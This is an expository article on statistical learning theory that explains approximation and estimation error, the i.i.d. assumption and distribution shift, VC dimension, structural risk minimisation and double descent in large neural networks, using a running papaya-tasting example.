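# Approximation and estimation error in supervised learning, and what changes when the test distribution differs from the training distribution

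## Training error, test error and the i.i.d. assumption

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the right answers attached and produces a rule for answering new cases. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have sorted by hand. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule that does well on its examples will also do well on new cases. The theory traces the avoidable errors of a learned rule to two causes. The set of rules available to the learner may contain no good one (approximation error), or a finite sample may lead the learner to choose the wrong rule from the set (estimation error). This analysis assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, which is not always true.

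### From a sample of fruit to a rule

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The newcomer records the colour (dark green to dark brown) and softness (rock hard to mushy) of m papayas, then tastes each one and labels it 1 if tasty and 0 if not. This gives a training sample S = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)), where each x is a pair of measurements and each y is a label. The learner has to turn S into a rule h that gives a label to any pair of measurements, including pairs that don't appear in S.

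How good a rule is depends on which papayas it is applied to. A probability distribution D specifies how often each combination of colour and softness appears in the market, and how likely a papaya with that combination is to taste good. Taste is given as a probability because two papayas can match in colour and softness but taste different. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) note in *Statistical Learning Theory* that labelling mistakes have the same effect, for example when people sort emails into spam and not spam. The learner has access to S but not to D.

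A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. For numbers, such as a baby's birth weight predicted from ultrasound measurements, it is often the squared difference between prediction and truth. The risk of a rule is its expected loss on a fresh example:

R_D(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

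Under the 0–1 loss, this is the probability that h mislabels the next papaya. The subscript is needed because a rule's risk is defined only with respect to a particular distribution.

Part of the risk is beyond anyone's power to remove. Write η(x) for the probability that a fruit with measurements x is tasty. The best conceivable rule predicts 1 wherever η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 everywhere else, and at each x it still errs with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average of that quantity over D is the Bayes risk, the lowest risk that any rule could have:

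B(D) = min over all rules g of R_D(g) = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))].

(The second equality holds for the 0–1 loss.) Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's gender from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, every rule that looks only at height will be wrong about at least 40% of them. More data would not lower this minimum error, but adding another measurement might.

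Since D is hidden, the learner cannot compute R_D(h). What it can compute is the average loss on the sample, called the empirical risk or training error:

R̂(h) = (1/m) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₘ), yₘ)].

Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, is the method of choosing a rule whose empirical risk is as low as possible. To use it, someone must first fix a hypothesis class H, the set of prediction rules from which the learner chooses. For papayas, H might be the set of all upright rectangles in the plane of colour and softness, where each rectangle stands for the rule "tasty inside, not tasty outside". ERM then returns

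h_S ∈ argmin over h in H of R̂(h).

If some rectangle separates tasty papayas from bad ones, one way to minimize training error is to draw the smallest rectangle that encloses every tasty papaya in S. We choose H, the class of rectangles, before seeing the data, and the choice expresses a belief, roughly that tasty papayas are neither too hard nor too soft and neither too green nor too brown.

### A learner that memorises

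A learner that holds no such belief and lets H contain every possible rule can predict badly on new data, as an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows. Suppose that papayas are spread evenly over a square in the plane of colour and softness, and that the tasty ones are exactly those in an inner square with half the area. The learner returns a rule that gives a new fruit the label of any fruit in S with exactly the same measurements, and otherwise labels it "not tasty".

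This rule has zero training error on any sample, and no rule can score lower, so ERM may well choose it. But the measurements vary continuously, so the probability that a new papaya exactly matches one in the sample is zero. The rule therefore calls every new papaya bad. Half of them are good, so its risk is 1/2 despite its zero training error, which is a clear case of overfitting. Tossing a coin for each new papaya would give the same risk, while the Bayes risk in this example is 0 because a papaya's position in the square completely determines its taste.

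A learner can also express the memorising rule as a polynomial, without an explicit lookup table. The polynomial is the product of the squared distances from x to each tasty fruit in S, with a minus sign in front. It equals zero at those fruit and is negative everywhere else, so the rule "tasty when the polynomial is at least zero" is the same memorising rule. ERM over polynomials of unlimited degree can therefore select it.

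The generalisation gap measures this failure as the learned rule's risk minus its empirical risk, R_D(h_S) − R̂(h_S). For the memorising learner, the gap is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. A rule with a small gap can still predict badly. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always answers "tasty" has a training error near 1/2 and a risk of 1/2, so its gap is close to zero even though it does no better than random guessing.

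Training error is a decent estimate of true error for a rule fixed before the sample is collected. The expected value of R̂(h) is then exactly R_D(h), and if losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of the two differing by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Training error misleads under ERM because ERM uses the sample to choose the rule, and if H contains every possible rule, one of them will always happen to fit the sample. Estimation error concerns how rich H can be before this becomes a problem.

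### Two assumptions under one abbreviation

Both the rectangle learner's prospects and Hoeffding's inequality depend on the sample being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) assumes that training instances and new instances are all independent draws from one true but unknown distribution. A footnote calls this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption and reasonably sets the issue aside, since the paper's puzzle, why models that fit their training data perfectly still generalise, arises even when nature is uniform.

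The i.i.d. assumption has two parts. First, the examples are independent of one another, so the taste of one papaya carries no information about which papaya comes next. Second, test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A short calculation from the textbook proof shows where each part is used.

Take a bad rule, one whose risk on D is greater than ε, and ask how likely it is to label all m training examples correctly and so pass for a perfect rule. On any single example it is right with probability at most 1 − ε. Over the whole sample,

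P(R̂(h) = 0) ≤ (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

A rule that is wrong a tenth of the time classifies all 50 examples correctly in about one of every 200 samples, since 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005. We can multiply the probabilities because the examples are independent. If all 50 papayas came off one tree and ripened together, the sample might provide little more information than a single fruit. Using 1 − ε as each factor requires past and future fruit to come from the same distribution D, because ε is the rule's error on future fruit. If the distributions differed, a rule could be right about every papaya in the sample and wrong about every future one, however large m is.

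Independence and identical distribution can fail separately. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider the full assumption safe for handwritten digits when the training images come from many different writers. In time-series prediction, researchers often cut training examples out of overlapping windows of one sequence, which makes the examples dependent. In drug discovery, both can fail. Laboratory tests are expensive, so only a few chemical compounds have labels, and chemists chose those few for their own reasons. The labeled compounds are therefore not independent draws from any population of compounds, and the compounds to which the learned rule is later applied may not resemble them.

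A guarantee is possible even when the training examples are not identically distributed. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an exercise in which the examples are independent, the i-th comes from its own distribution Dᵢ, and some rule in H labels them all correctly. The bound e^(−εm) still holds if risk is measured on the average distribution (D₁ + … + Dₘ)/m. A newcomer who buys half the papayas in one market and half in another therefore gets a guarantee for an even mixture of the two. If the risk on the mixture is at most ε, the risk in each market alone is at most 2ε, but the guarantee does not cover a third market.

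The key is therefore how closely the source distribution, which produced the training data, matches the target distribution, on which the rule will be judged. Any difference between them is a distribution shift.

### What a held-out test set estimates

The usual protection against memorisation is to keep some labelled examples away from the learner and score the finished rule on them. For n such examples and a loss between 0 and 1, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive from Hoeffding's inequality that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

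|R̂_test(h) − R_D(h)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. The formula does not depend on the hypothesis class or the training method. Training error cannot reveal that the memorising rule fails, but a test on a few hundred new papayas would, because the rule would score near 50%.

The formula holds only if nobody used the test examples to choose h. If someone compares r candidate rules on the same held-out examples and keeps the best, a margin that covers all the candidates has ln(2r/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). For 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the margin grows to about 2 percentage points. This increase is mild, but it is why practitioners commonly split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing among candidates, and a test set for the final estimate.

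A second condition, which is easier to overlook, is that the D in the formula is the distribution that produced the held-out examples. When someone makes the test set by randomly splitting one dataset, that is the source distribution. Suppose that one papaya in 50 at the home market is a tasty fruit of a variety that stays green, and that the learned rule gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its risk at home is 2%, and the test score will be close to 2%. In a market where half the papayas are of that kind, the same rule has a risk of 50%. A test set a hundred times larger from the home market would estimate the 2% more precisely, but would not reveal the higher risk elsewhere.

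People use "test error" for both the score on held-out data and the error rate in actual use. These estimate the same quantity only if the held-out data and the data in actual use come from the same distribution, which is the "identically distributed" part of the i.i.d. assumption.

### Where the framework came from

In the 1930s, Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved the first theorem on averages that converge simultaneously for a whole collection of functions. Statistical learning theory began in Russia in the 1960s with Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Sterkenburg and colleagues credit Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 paper with the central result, that empirical risk approaches risk simultaneously for every rule in H exactly when a measure of the richness of H is finite. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1991) presented ERM alongside a second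 principle, structural risk minimisation, which adds a penalty for the richness of the class.

Computer scientists approached the subject differently. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which concepts a machine could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. His definition requires a procedure that, with high probability, outputs a program with only a small error, which is now called "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning. A routine named EXAMPLES supplies each positive example v with probability D(v), and the error of the learned program is the total probability, under the same distribution D, of the positive examples that it misses. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) combined the two traditions and again used one fixed distribution P both to generate the examples and to measure the error. Its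 sample sizes are sufficient for every P, provided that the training and test examples come from the same P.

Under Valiant's definition, teacher and learner must agree on nearly all natural inputs, but their behaviour on unnatural ones "is irrelevant". In his example, a robot that can recognise elephants teaches other robots by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. The other robots may end up with programs that disagree about things that never appear, but by the definition they have still learned the concept. Valiant suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless for this reason.

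That position is defensible as long as the robots stay where they learned. If they move somewhere with different animals, inputs that used to be unnatural become ordinary, and the hidden disagreements start to matter. Some of the theory still applies after the move, since risk and Bayes risk are defined for any distribution and ERM can be run on any sample. The bound on the probability that a bad rule does well on the training sample by chance clearly does depend on source and target having the same distribution, which is the second half of the i.i.d. assumption. It is less obvious whether that half is also needed for the two claims people most often take from the theory, that more data helps and that a richer class of rules increases estimation error.

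## Approximation error and estimation error

Both claims rest on a way of splitting a learned rule's risk into parts. Write h* for a rule in H with the lowest risk on D, which is the best choice the learner could have made. Adding and subtracting R_D(h*) and the Bayes risk B(D) gives an identity:

R_D(h_S) = B(D) + [R_D(h*) − B(D)] + [R_D(h_S) − R_D(h*)].

The approximation error is R_D(h*) − B(D), the added risk from restricting the choice to H. The estimation error is R_D(h_S) − R_D(h*), the added risk from having only a sample to choose with. Neither can be negative, because no rule has a risk below B(D) and no rule in H has a risk below R_D(h*). Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that approximation error does not depend on the data and that enlarging H can never increase it. They liken estimation error to the problem of testing many hypotheses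 at once, because too many rules look equally good on a small dataset.

Suppose a learner predicts whether a papaya is tasty from its softness alone, which is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Fruit with softness between 0.2 and 0.5, or between 0.6 and 0.9, is tasty with probability 0.9. All other fruit is tasty with probability 0.1. The best possible rule predicts "tasty" only in those two bands and still errs on a tenth of the fruit, so the Bayes risk is 0.10. Now let H contain only rules that predict "tasty" on a single interval. The best such interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9 and includes the gap between the bands. The gap holds a tenth of the fruit, and the rule errs there with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, so the approximation error is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If ERM picks the interval from 0.25 to 0.9 because of an unlucky sample, it misses a strip holding a twentieth of the fruit, which adds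 an estimation error of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The learned rule's risk is then 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.22.

A larger sample would tend to reduce only the estimation error of 0.04. Allowing rules with two intervals would remove the approximation error of 0.08, but the learner would have more rules to choose from, so the estimation error would probably grow. Only a further measurement, such as colour, could lower the Bayes error of 0.10.

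Definitions of approximation error differ on whether it includes the Bayes risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include it, so their approximation error is all of R_D(h*), and Sterkenburg (2026) does the same in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf subtract it, as in the identity above. In the papaya market, the approximation error is 0.18 with the Bayes risk included and 0.08 without it. The difference matters when deciding whether to enlarge H, because a richer class can remove the 0.08 but not the 0.10 that is Bayes risk.

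### Estimation error, the generalisation gap and variance

Estimation error is easy to confuse with the generalisation gap because both tend to shrink as the sample grows. The gap is the difference between the learned rule's risk and its training error, while estimation error is the difference between the learned rule's risk and that of the best rule in H. If taste is a fair coin toss whatever the fruit's measurements, every rule has risk 1/2, so estimation error is zero for every learner. Yet a learner that memorises its sample has zero training error and therefore a gap of 1/2. Conversely, if half the fruit is bad and H contains a rectangle that classifies every fruit correctly, a learner that always answers "tasty" has an estimation error of 1/2, even though its gap is near zero.

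Under ERM the two quantities are linked. Estimation error splits further:

R_D(h_S) − R_D(h*) = [R_D(h_S) − R̂(h_S)] + [R̂(h_S) − R̂(h*)] + [R̂(h*) − R_D(h*)].

Under ERM, R̂(h_S) − R̂(h*) is never positive. The difference R̂(h*) − R_D(h*) averages to zero over samples, because h* doesn't depend on the sample and the sample comes from D. That leaves only the generalisation gap, R_D(h_S) − R̂(h_S), so ERM's expected estimation error is at most its expected generalisation gap, as Rakhlin shows in *Online Methods in Machine Learning*. The learner that always answers "tasty" does not minimise training error, so this bound does not apply to it.

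Variance is closer to estimation error, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf remark that statisticians use "variance" and "bias" as names for estimation and approximation error. The match depends on the loss, the class and the definition of variance. For squared loss, *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives the equation

R_D(h_S) − R_D(h*) = E[(h_S(x) − h*(x))²]

on the condition that the learner can move a little from h* both towards h_S and away from it without leaving H, as it always can in a linear class. The text labels the right-hand side "variance". More often, though, variance means the spread of the learned rule around its own average over all possible samples, and that average need not be h*. A learner that returns the same poor rule whatever the data has no variance in this common sense, but it may have a large estimation error. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) accordingly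 treats the two decompositions as qualitatively similar but not identical.

### When the search stops early

Theorists usually analyse estimation error for a learner that finds the rule h_S with the lowest training error in H. In a large class that search can take too long, so practical algorithms stop before it is complete. Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, add a term to account for this. Their algorithm returns a rule h̃ whose training error exceeds the minimum by less than some tolerance ρ. The optimisation error is R_D(h̃) − R_D(h_S), and the risk of h̃ is the sum of Bayes risk, approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error. (Bottou and Bousquet average each term over training sets.) Optimisation error can be negative, since a rule that fits the sample slightly worse may predict better.

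How much effort to spend on the search depends on which resource is scarce. If examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, the learner can make ρ tiny, leaving only the tradeoff between approximation and estimation error. If time is scarce, a rough search using many examples can do better than a careful search using few. Bottou and Bousquet work this out for rules that are linear in their parameters, with a convex loss. Gradient descent uses the whole sample for every adjustment of the parameters, while stochastic gradient descent uses a single random example. The stochastic method is poor at minimising training error, because it needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ, while gradient descent needs a number proportional to log(1/ρ). But each stochastic step takes little computation, however large the sample is. The time the stochastic method needs to bring the excess error down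 to a level ε grows as 1/ε, while the time for gradient descent grows somewhat faster than 1/ε at best and faster than 1/ε² at worst.

Rakhlin similarly concludes from his own bounds that there is no need to reduce optimisation error below the estimation error, because the sample does not determine the best rule more precisely than that.

### Why H must leave rules out

A learner could avoid approximation error altogether if H contained every possible rule. The memorising learner shows how that can go wrong, but perhaps a cleverer algorithm would cope. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out. Take any algorithm for learning yes-or-no labels and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that there is a distribution D on which

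- some rule has zero risk, and
- with probability at least 1/7 over the sample, the algorithm returns a rule with risk at least 1/8.

The proof pairs up possible worlds that the algorithm cannot distinguish. Suppose there are 2m possible inputs, such as 2m kinds of papaya, all equally common. There are 2^(2m) ways to label the kinds as tasty or not, and each labelling is a possible world in which one rule is perfect. For any fixed choice of the m papayas that the newcomer tastes, at least m kinds remain untasted. For any untasted kind v, the worlds can be grouped into pairs that differ only in the label of v. The newcomer's sample is the same in both worlds of a pair, so the algorithm returns the same rule in both, and that rule is wrong about v in exactly one of them. Averaged over all worlds, the algorithm is therefore wrong about v half the time.

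The same holds for every untasted kind. Since these make up at least half of the market, the average risk over all worlds is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one world must then have an expected risk of at least 1/4, and its distribution is the D in the theorem. Under D, the risk reaches 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because if that probability were some p below 1/7, the expected risk would be at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is less than 1/4.

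If the number of possible inputs is more than k times the sample size, the lower bound on the expected risk rises from 1/4 to 1/2 − 1/(2k). This is 0.45 for k = 10 and approaches 1/2, the risk of random guessing, as k increases. Measurements that vary continuously have infinitely many possible values, so every finite sample is too small.

The bad world depends on the algorithm, so the theorem does not make all algorithms equally good on a given task. A different algorithm may do well in that world, for example ERM over a small class that happens to contain the true labelling. The training papayas and the future ones come from the same D, so the failure does not involve any shift. When H contains every rule, the approximation error is zero. The Bayes risk is also zero in these worlds, so all of the risk is estimation error, and without some restriction on H no algorithm can keep it small in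 every world.

### How many examples a finite class needs

Restricting H to finitely many rules is enough to control estimation error. The proof starts with a property of samples. Call S representative to within ε/2 if training error is close to risk for every rule in H at once:

|R̂(h) − R_D(h)| ≤ ε/2 for every h in H.

On a representative sample, ERM has to choose well:

R_D(h_S) ≤ R̂(h_S) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R_D(h*) + ε.

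The middle inequality holds because h_S minimizes training error over H, and the other two hold because the sample is representative. So the estimation error is at most ε. The sample has to be representative for every rule in H because we don't know in advance which one ERM will return.

We still need to find how large a sample must be to be representative with high probability. For a fixed rule h, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability that R̂(h) differs from the rule's risk on D by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). This bound uses both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Because the examples are independent, their chance errors tend to cancel out, so the probability falls exponentially with m. If the training examples came from a distribution other than D, R̂(h) would converge just as fast, but to the rule's risk on that distribution.

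The step from one rule to all of them uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This is true of any events, so the step needs neither half of the i.i.d. assumption. The probability that some rule in H deviates by more than ε/2 is therefore at most 2|H|e^(−mε²/2), where |H| is the number of rules. Requiring this to be no larger than δ gives

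m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

An estimation error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) requires 2,120 examples for a class of 1,000 rules and 3,501 for a class of a million. Multiplying the number of rules by a thousand adds only about 1,380 examples because the required sample size grows with the logarithm of |H|. Halving ε has a larger effect, quadrupling the number of examples.

The sample can be much smaller if some rule in H is perfect. Summing the earlier bound e^(−εm) over all the bad rules in the class gives m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε, which is 100 examples instead of 2,120 for the 1,000 rules. When a perfect rule exists, a single mistake eliminates a candidate. Otherwise the learner must compare two noisy averages, for example to tell a rule that errs 30% of the time from one that errs 40% of the time.

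The finite-class formula also gives a rough answer for infinite classes, since a computer stores each number with finitely many bits. A rectangle in the plane of colour and softness is defined by four numbers. With 64 bits for each, there are at most 2^256 rectangles, and the formula gives about 36,200 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 32 bits it gives about 18,500, although the two sets of rectangles are practically the same. The formula counts rectangles that differ only in the last decimal place as separate opportunities for error, even though they label nearly every papaya alike. A better measure of richness would count how many different ways the rules can label a set of points.

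### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points with 0s and 1s, it contains a rule that produces that labelling. The VC dimension of H, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Rules that call a papaya tasty when its softness is below some threshold can shatter a single point but no pair, because a rule that rejects the firmer of two fruits must reject the softer one too. Their VC dimension is 1, whether the threshold can take ten values or infinitely many. Rules that accept an interval of softness have VC dimension 2, since they cannot accept two fruits and reject one whose softness lies between theirs.

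The VC dimension of upright rectangles is 4, because they can produce every labelling of some set of four points but not of any set of five. Four points arranged in a diamond can have any labelling, because a rectangle can include or exclude each one separately. With five points, a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point also contains any other points, so no rectangle can include those extreme points and exclude the rest.

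In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. The class of classifiers that label each point by the sign of a sine wave has one adjustable parameter, the frequency, but infinite VC dimension.

The no-free-lunch argument applies to any set of points that H shatters. If H shatters 2m points, every labelling of them corresponds to a rule in H, so the earlier pairing of worlds still works. Any algorithm trained on m examples will therefore fail on some task for which H contains a perfect rule. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters arbitrarily large sets, so no sample size is enough for it.

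Finite VC dimension, in contrast, is always enough. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways once m exceeds d + 1, so the count grows at most as a power of m and no longer doubles with each extra point. By a slightly sharper form of the lemma, rectangles can label 100 papayas in at most about 4.1 million of the roughly 10^30 possible ways.

To use this count, the proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of m examples from D, whose average loss stands in for the true risk. Only the labels on these 2m points matter, so rules that agree on all of them count as one. Since the 2m examples are independent and come from the same D, exchanging the i-th training example with the i-th imaginary one changes no probabilities. We can therefore toss a coin for each pair to decide which example belongs to which sample. Hoeffding's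 inequality then limits the difference between the two averages for each labelling, and the union bound covers at most (2em/d)^d labellings instead of infinitely many rules. The exchange requires future examples to have the same distribution as past ones.

The resulting fundamental theorem of statistical learning applies to yes-or-no labels with the 0–1 loss. A class has finite VC dimension exactly when it has the uniform convergence property, meaning that for every ε and δ some sample size makes samples representative with probability 1 − δ, whatever D is. It also has finite VC dimension exactly when ERM, or indeed any algorithm, can reliably come close to the best rule in the class. The number of examples needed lies between two constant multiples of

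(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

so the guaranteed limit on estimation error shrinks roughly as √(d/m). The lower limit on the sample size means that nobody can improve on this rate for all distributions at once. On particular distributions ERM may do far better, and Bottou and Bousquet cite conditions under which the error falls almost as fast as 1/m. The √(d/m) rate is therefore a guarantee for the worst case and a poor forecast of what happens in a typical one. The difference matters for large neural networks, whose test error can keep falling as they grow beyond the size needed to fit every training example.

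The equivalence does not hold for every kind of learning problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that some problems are learnable even though uniform convergence fails, and that for some of these, ERM fails but another method works.

### Structural risk minimisation

ERM needs a single class, fixed in advance, but the person choosing it often has only a rough idea of how rich it should be. For example, polynomial rules of degree n in one variable have VC dimension n + 1, so the class for each degree is learnable, but the class of all polynomial rules has infinite VC dimension. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation (SRM) uses the data to help choose the degree.

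Arrange the rules in a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, and so on, with finite VC dimensions d₁, d₂, and so on. Give each class a weight w(n) so that the weights add up to at most 1, for instance w(n) = 2^(−n). The weights divide the permitted failure probability δ among the classes, with a share of w(n)δ for Hₙ. By the union bound, the following then holds for every class and every rule in it at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

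R_D(h) ≤ R̂(h) + c·√((dₙ + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where c is a constant. SRM returns the rule that makes the right-hand side smallest. It accepts a higher training error if the rule comes from a sufficiently simple class, and machine-learning researchers call such a penalty on complexity regularisation.

SRM can reject the memorising polynomial from the papaya example. With 100 papayas in the sample, 50 of them tasty, that polynomial has degree 100 in two variables, and the class of such polynomials has VC dimension 5,151. The penalty is on the order of √(5,151/100) ≈ 7, while risk cannot exceed 1. Even with no training mistakes, the polynomial therefore has a larger risk bound than a simple rule that makes a few.

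This flexibility requires few extra examples. If the best rule lies in Hₙ and Hₙ has VC dimension n, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calculate that SRM needs at most about 8C·ln(2n)/ε² more examples, where C is a constant, than a learner who knew the right class from the start. But nobody knows n beforehand, so the user cannot calculate in advance how many examples will be enough for SRM, although they could for ERM over one class of finite VC dimension.

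The order of the classes also has to come from somewhere. One option is to write each rule as a string of bits, in a code where no rule's string begins another's, and to prefer short strings. For a rule of length |h| the bound becomes

R_D(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.07 for a rule of 100 bits and 0.50 for one of 5,000 bits. This preference for the shorter rule depends on the code, since a different code could give the 5,000-bit rule a three-bit string and reverse the preference. The bound therefore doesn't prove Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David argue that no rule inherently generalises better than another. The bound holds because someone chose the code before seeing the sample, which is a weak form of committing to a rule in advance.

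Sterkenburg discusses a related puzzle from the philosophy of science, in which someone who has seen the data constructs a rule that fits them perfectly, puts it alone in the first class of the sequence, and has SRM select it with almost no penalty. The guarantee does not cover this case because it applies only to sequences fixed before sampling. Among the sequences that qualify, the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. The bounds hold equally whether polynomials are sorted by degree, which seems natural, or in a less natural way.

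### Approximation error and knowledge of the domain

The results proved so far limit estimation error. Sterkenburg stresses that the theory can show how to learn a rule nearly as good as the best rule in H, but whether H contains a good rule is an informal judgement about the task. The bounds on estimation error hold for every distribution, but no useful bound on approximation error could. If H has finite VC dimension, it fails to shatter some sets of points, and a distribution concentrated on such a set can have labels that no rule in H reproduces.

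Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an exercise that compares two algorithms for predicting heart attacks. One looks for a rectangle in the plane of blood pressure and body-mass index. The other looks for a five-dimensional box that also uses age, physical activity and income. Boxes in k dimensions have VC dimension 2k, so the two classes have VC dimensions 4 and 10, and the larger one needs roughly two and a half times as many patients for the same guarantee. Learning theory gives this ratio, but the accuracy gained from the extra measurements depends on what causes heart attacks, and medical knowledge is a better guide to that than a theorem.

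On its own, the theory is always a reason to choose the smaller class. Sterkenburg observes that this reasoning leads in the end to a class with a single rule, which has no estimation error and leaves nothing to learn. People choose larger classes because they believe a good rule lies outside such a small one.

Data can show after training that H was a bad choice. On a representative sample, training error is close to risk, so a high training error under ERM means that even the best rule in H has a high risk. Sterkenburg calls this the "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee and considers it valuable even when H turns out to be poor. In the market with two varieties of papaya, a large sample would show that no interval has a risk much below 0.18, but not that 0.08 of this comes from the choice of intervals and 0.10 from the fruit. The newcomer therefore would not know whether to try a richer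 class or buy a better measuring device.

SRM can make approximation error vanish as well, by letting H grow with the sample. With a suitable sequence of classes, its risk approaches the Bayes risk on every distribution, a property called universal consistency. But the speed depends on the unknown D and can be arbitrarily slow, so universal consistency implies nothing about any particular sample size, and no fixed number of examples is enough to match the best conceivable rule on every task. Even the memorising learner is universally consistent when the set of possible inputs is countable, because its sample eventually includes almost all the inputs it will be tested on.

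Practitioners used to resolve the tradeoff by choosing small classes. Sterkenburg cites LeCun and colleagues, who in 1989 designed a neural network for handwritten digits with as few free parameters as possible, partly to lower its VC dimension. Deep learning instead uses rich, generic classes that build in few assumptions about the task. Approximation error is then a minor concern, but the guarantees become very weak. For a network with a million parameters of 64 bits each, the finite-class formula at ε = 0.1 gives a sample size of about 9 billion labelled examples.

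## The tradeoff in large neural networks when nothing shifts

Networks with a million parameters predict well after training on far fewer examples, often tens of thousands. This cannot refute the split of risk into Bayes risk, approximation error and estimation error, which is an identity, or uniform-convergence bounds, which are theorems that hold whenever the i.i.d. assumption does. But a true bound can be vacuous, as is a guarantee that the error rate is below 7, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) notes that a uniform-convergence bound may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

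The U-shaped curve of test error describes an expectation that as H grows, test error first falls because approximation error shrinks, then rises because estimation error grows faster than approximation error falls. This expectation is neither an identity nor a theorem, and some experiments have shown it to be false.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which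 has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

A class that can fit random labels on its whole training set is too rich for the VC bound to be useful. The same paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n examples with d measurements each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, that is 103,072 parameters.

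Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the results with random labels count against the view that training only ever reaches a small subclass of H that is simple enough for the bounds to work. If the subclass were that simple, training error would be close to risk. Every rule has a high risk when the labels are random, so training error should have been high too, but it was zero.

Explicit regularisation doesn't explain why large networks generalise well either. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Parameter count is also a poor predictor of test accuracy. A fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters fitted the true training labels perfectly too, but its test accuracy was only 52.39%.

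### Test error beyond the interpolation threshold

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error while enlarging H past what they call the interpolation threshold, the point where H can fit every training example. In one experiment, the learner classified handwritten digits from MNIST using N fixed random functions of the pixels, and adjusted only the weights on these N features. When several sets of weights fitted the sample equally well, the learner took the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, the minimum-norm solution.

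With 10,000 training digits, test error followed the U-shaped curve while N was below 10,000. At N = 10,000 the rule fitted the sample exactly and had no predictive ability. As N grew further, test error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent. They also found it in random forests and in two-layer networks. For the networks, which were trained on 4,000 digits, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the number of classes.

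Approximation error can't explain the peak, since adding features never increases it and classes with fewer features already contained fairly accurate rules. Most of the excess risk at N = 10,000 was therefore estimation error, which must have fallen as H grew further. This fall is consistent with the VC bound, which is a worst-case limit.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the minimum-norm choice. At the threshold, the learner has almost no freedom in how it fits the data and may need huge weights. A richer class contains more functions that fit the data exactly, including smoother ones with smaller weights. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points on a line, the scaled norm of the weights was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

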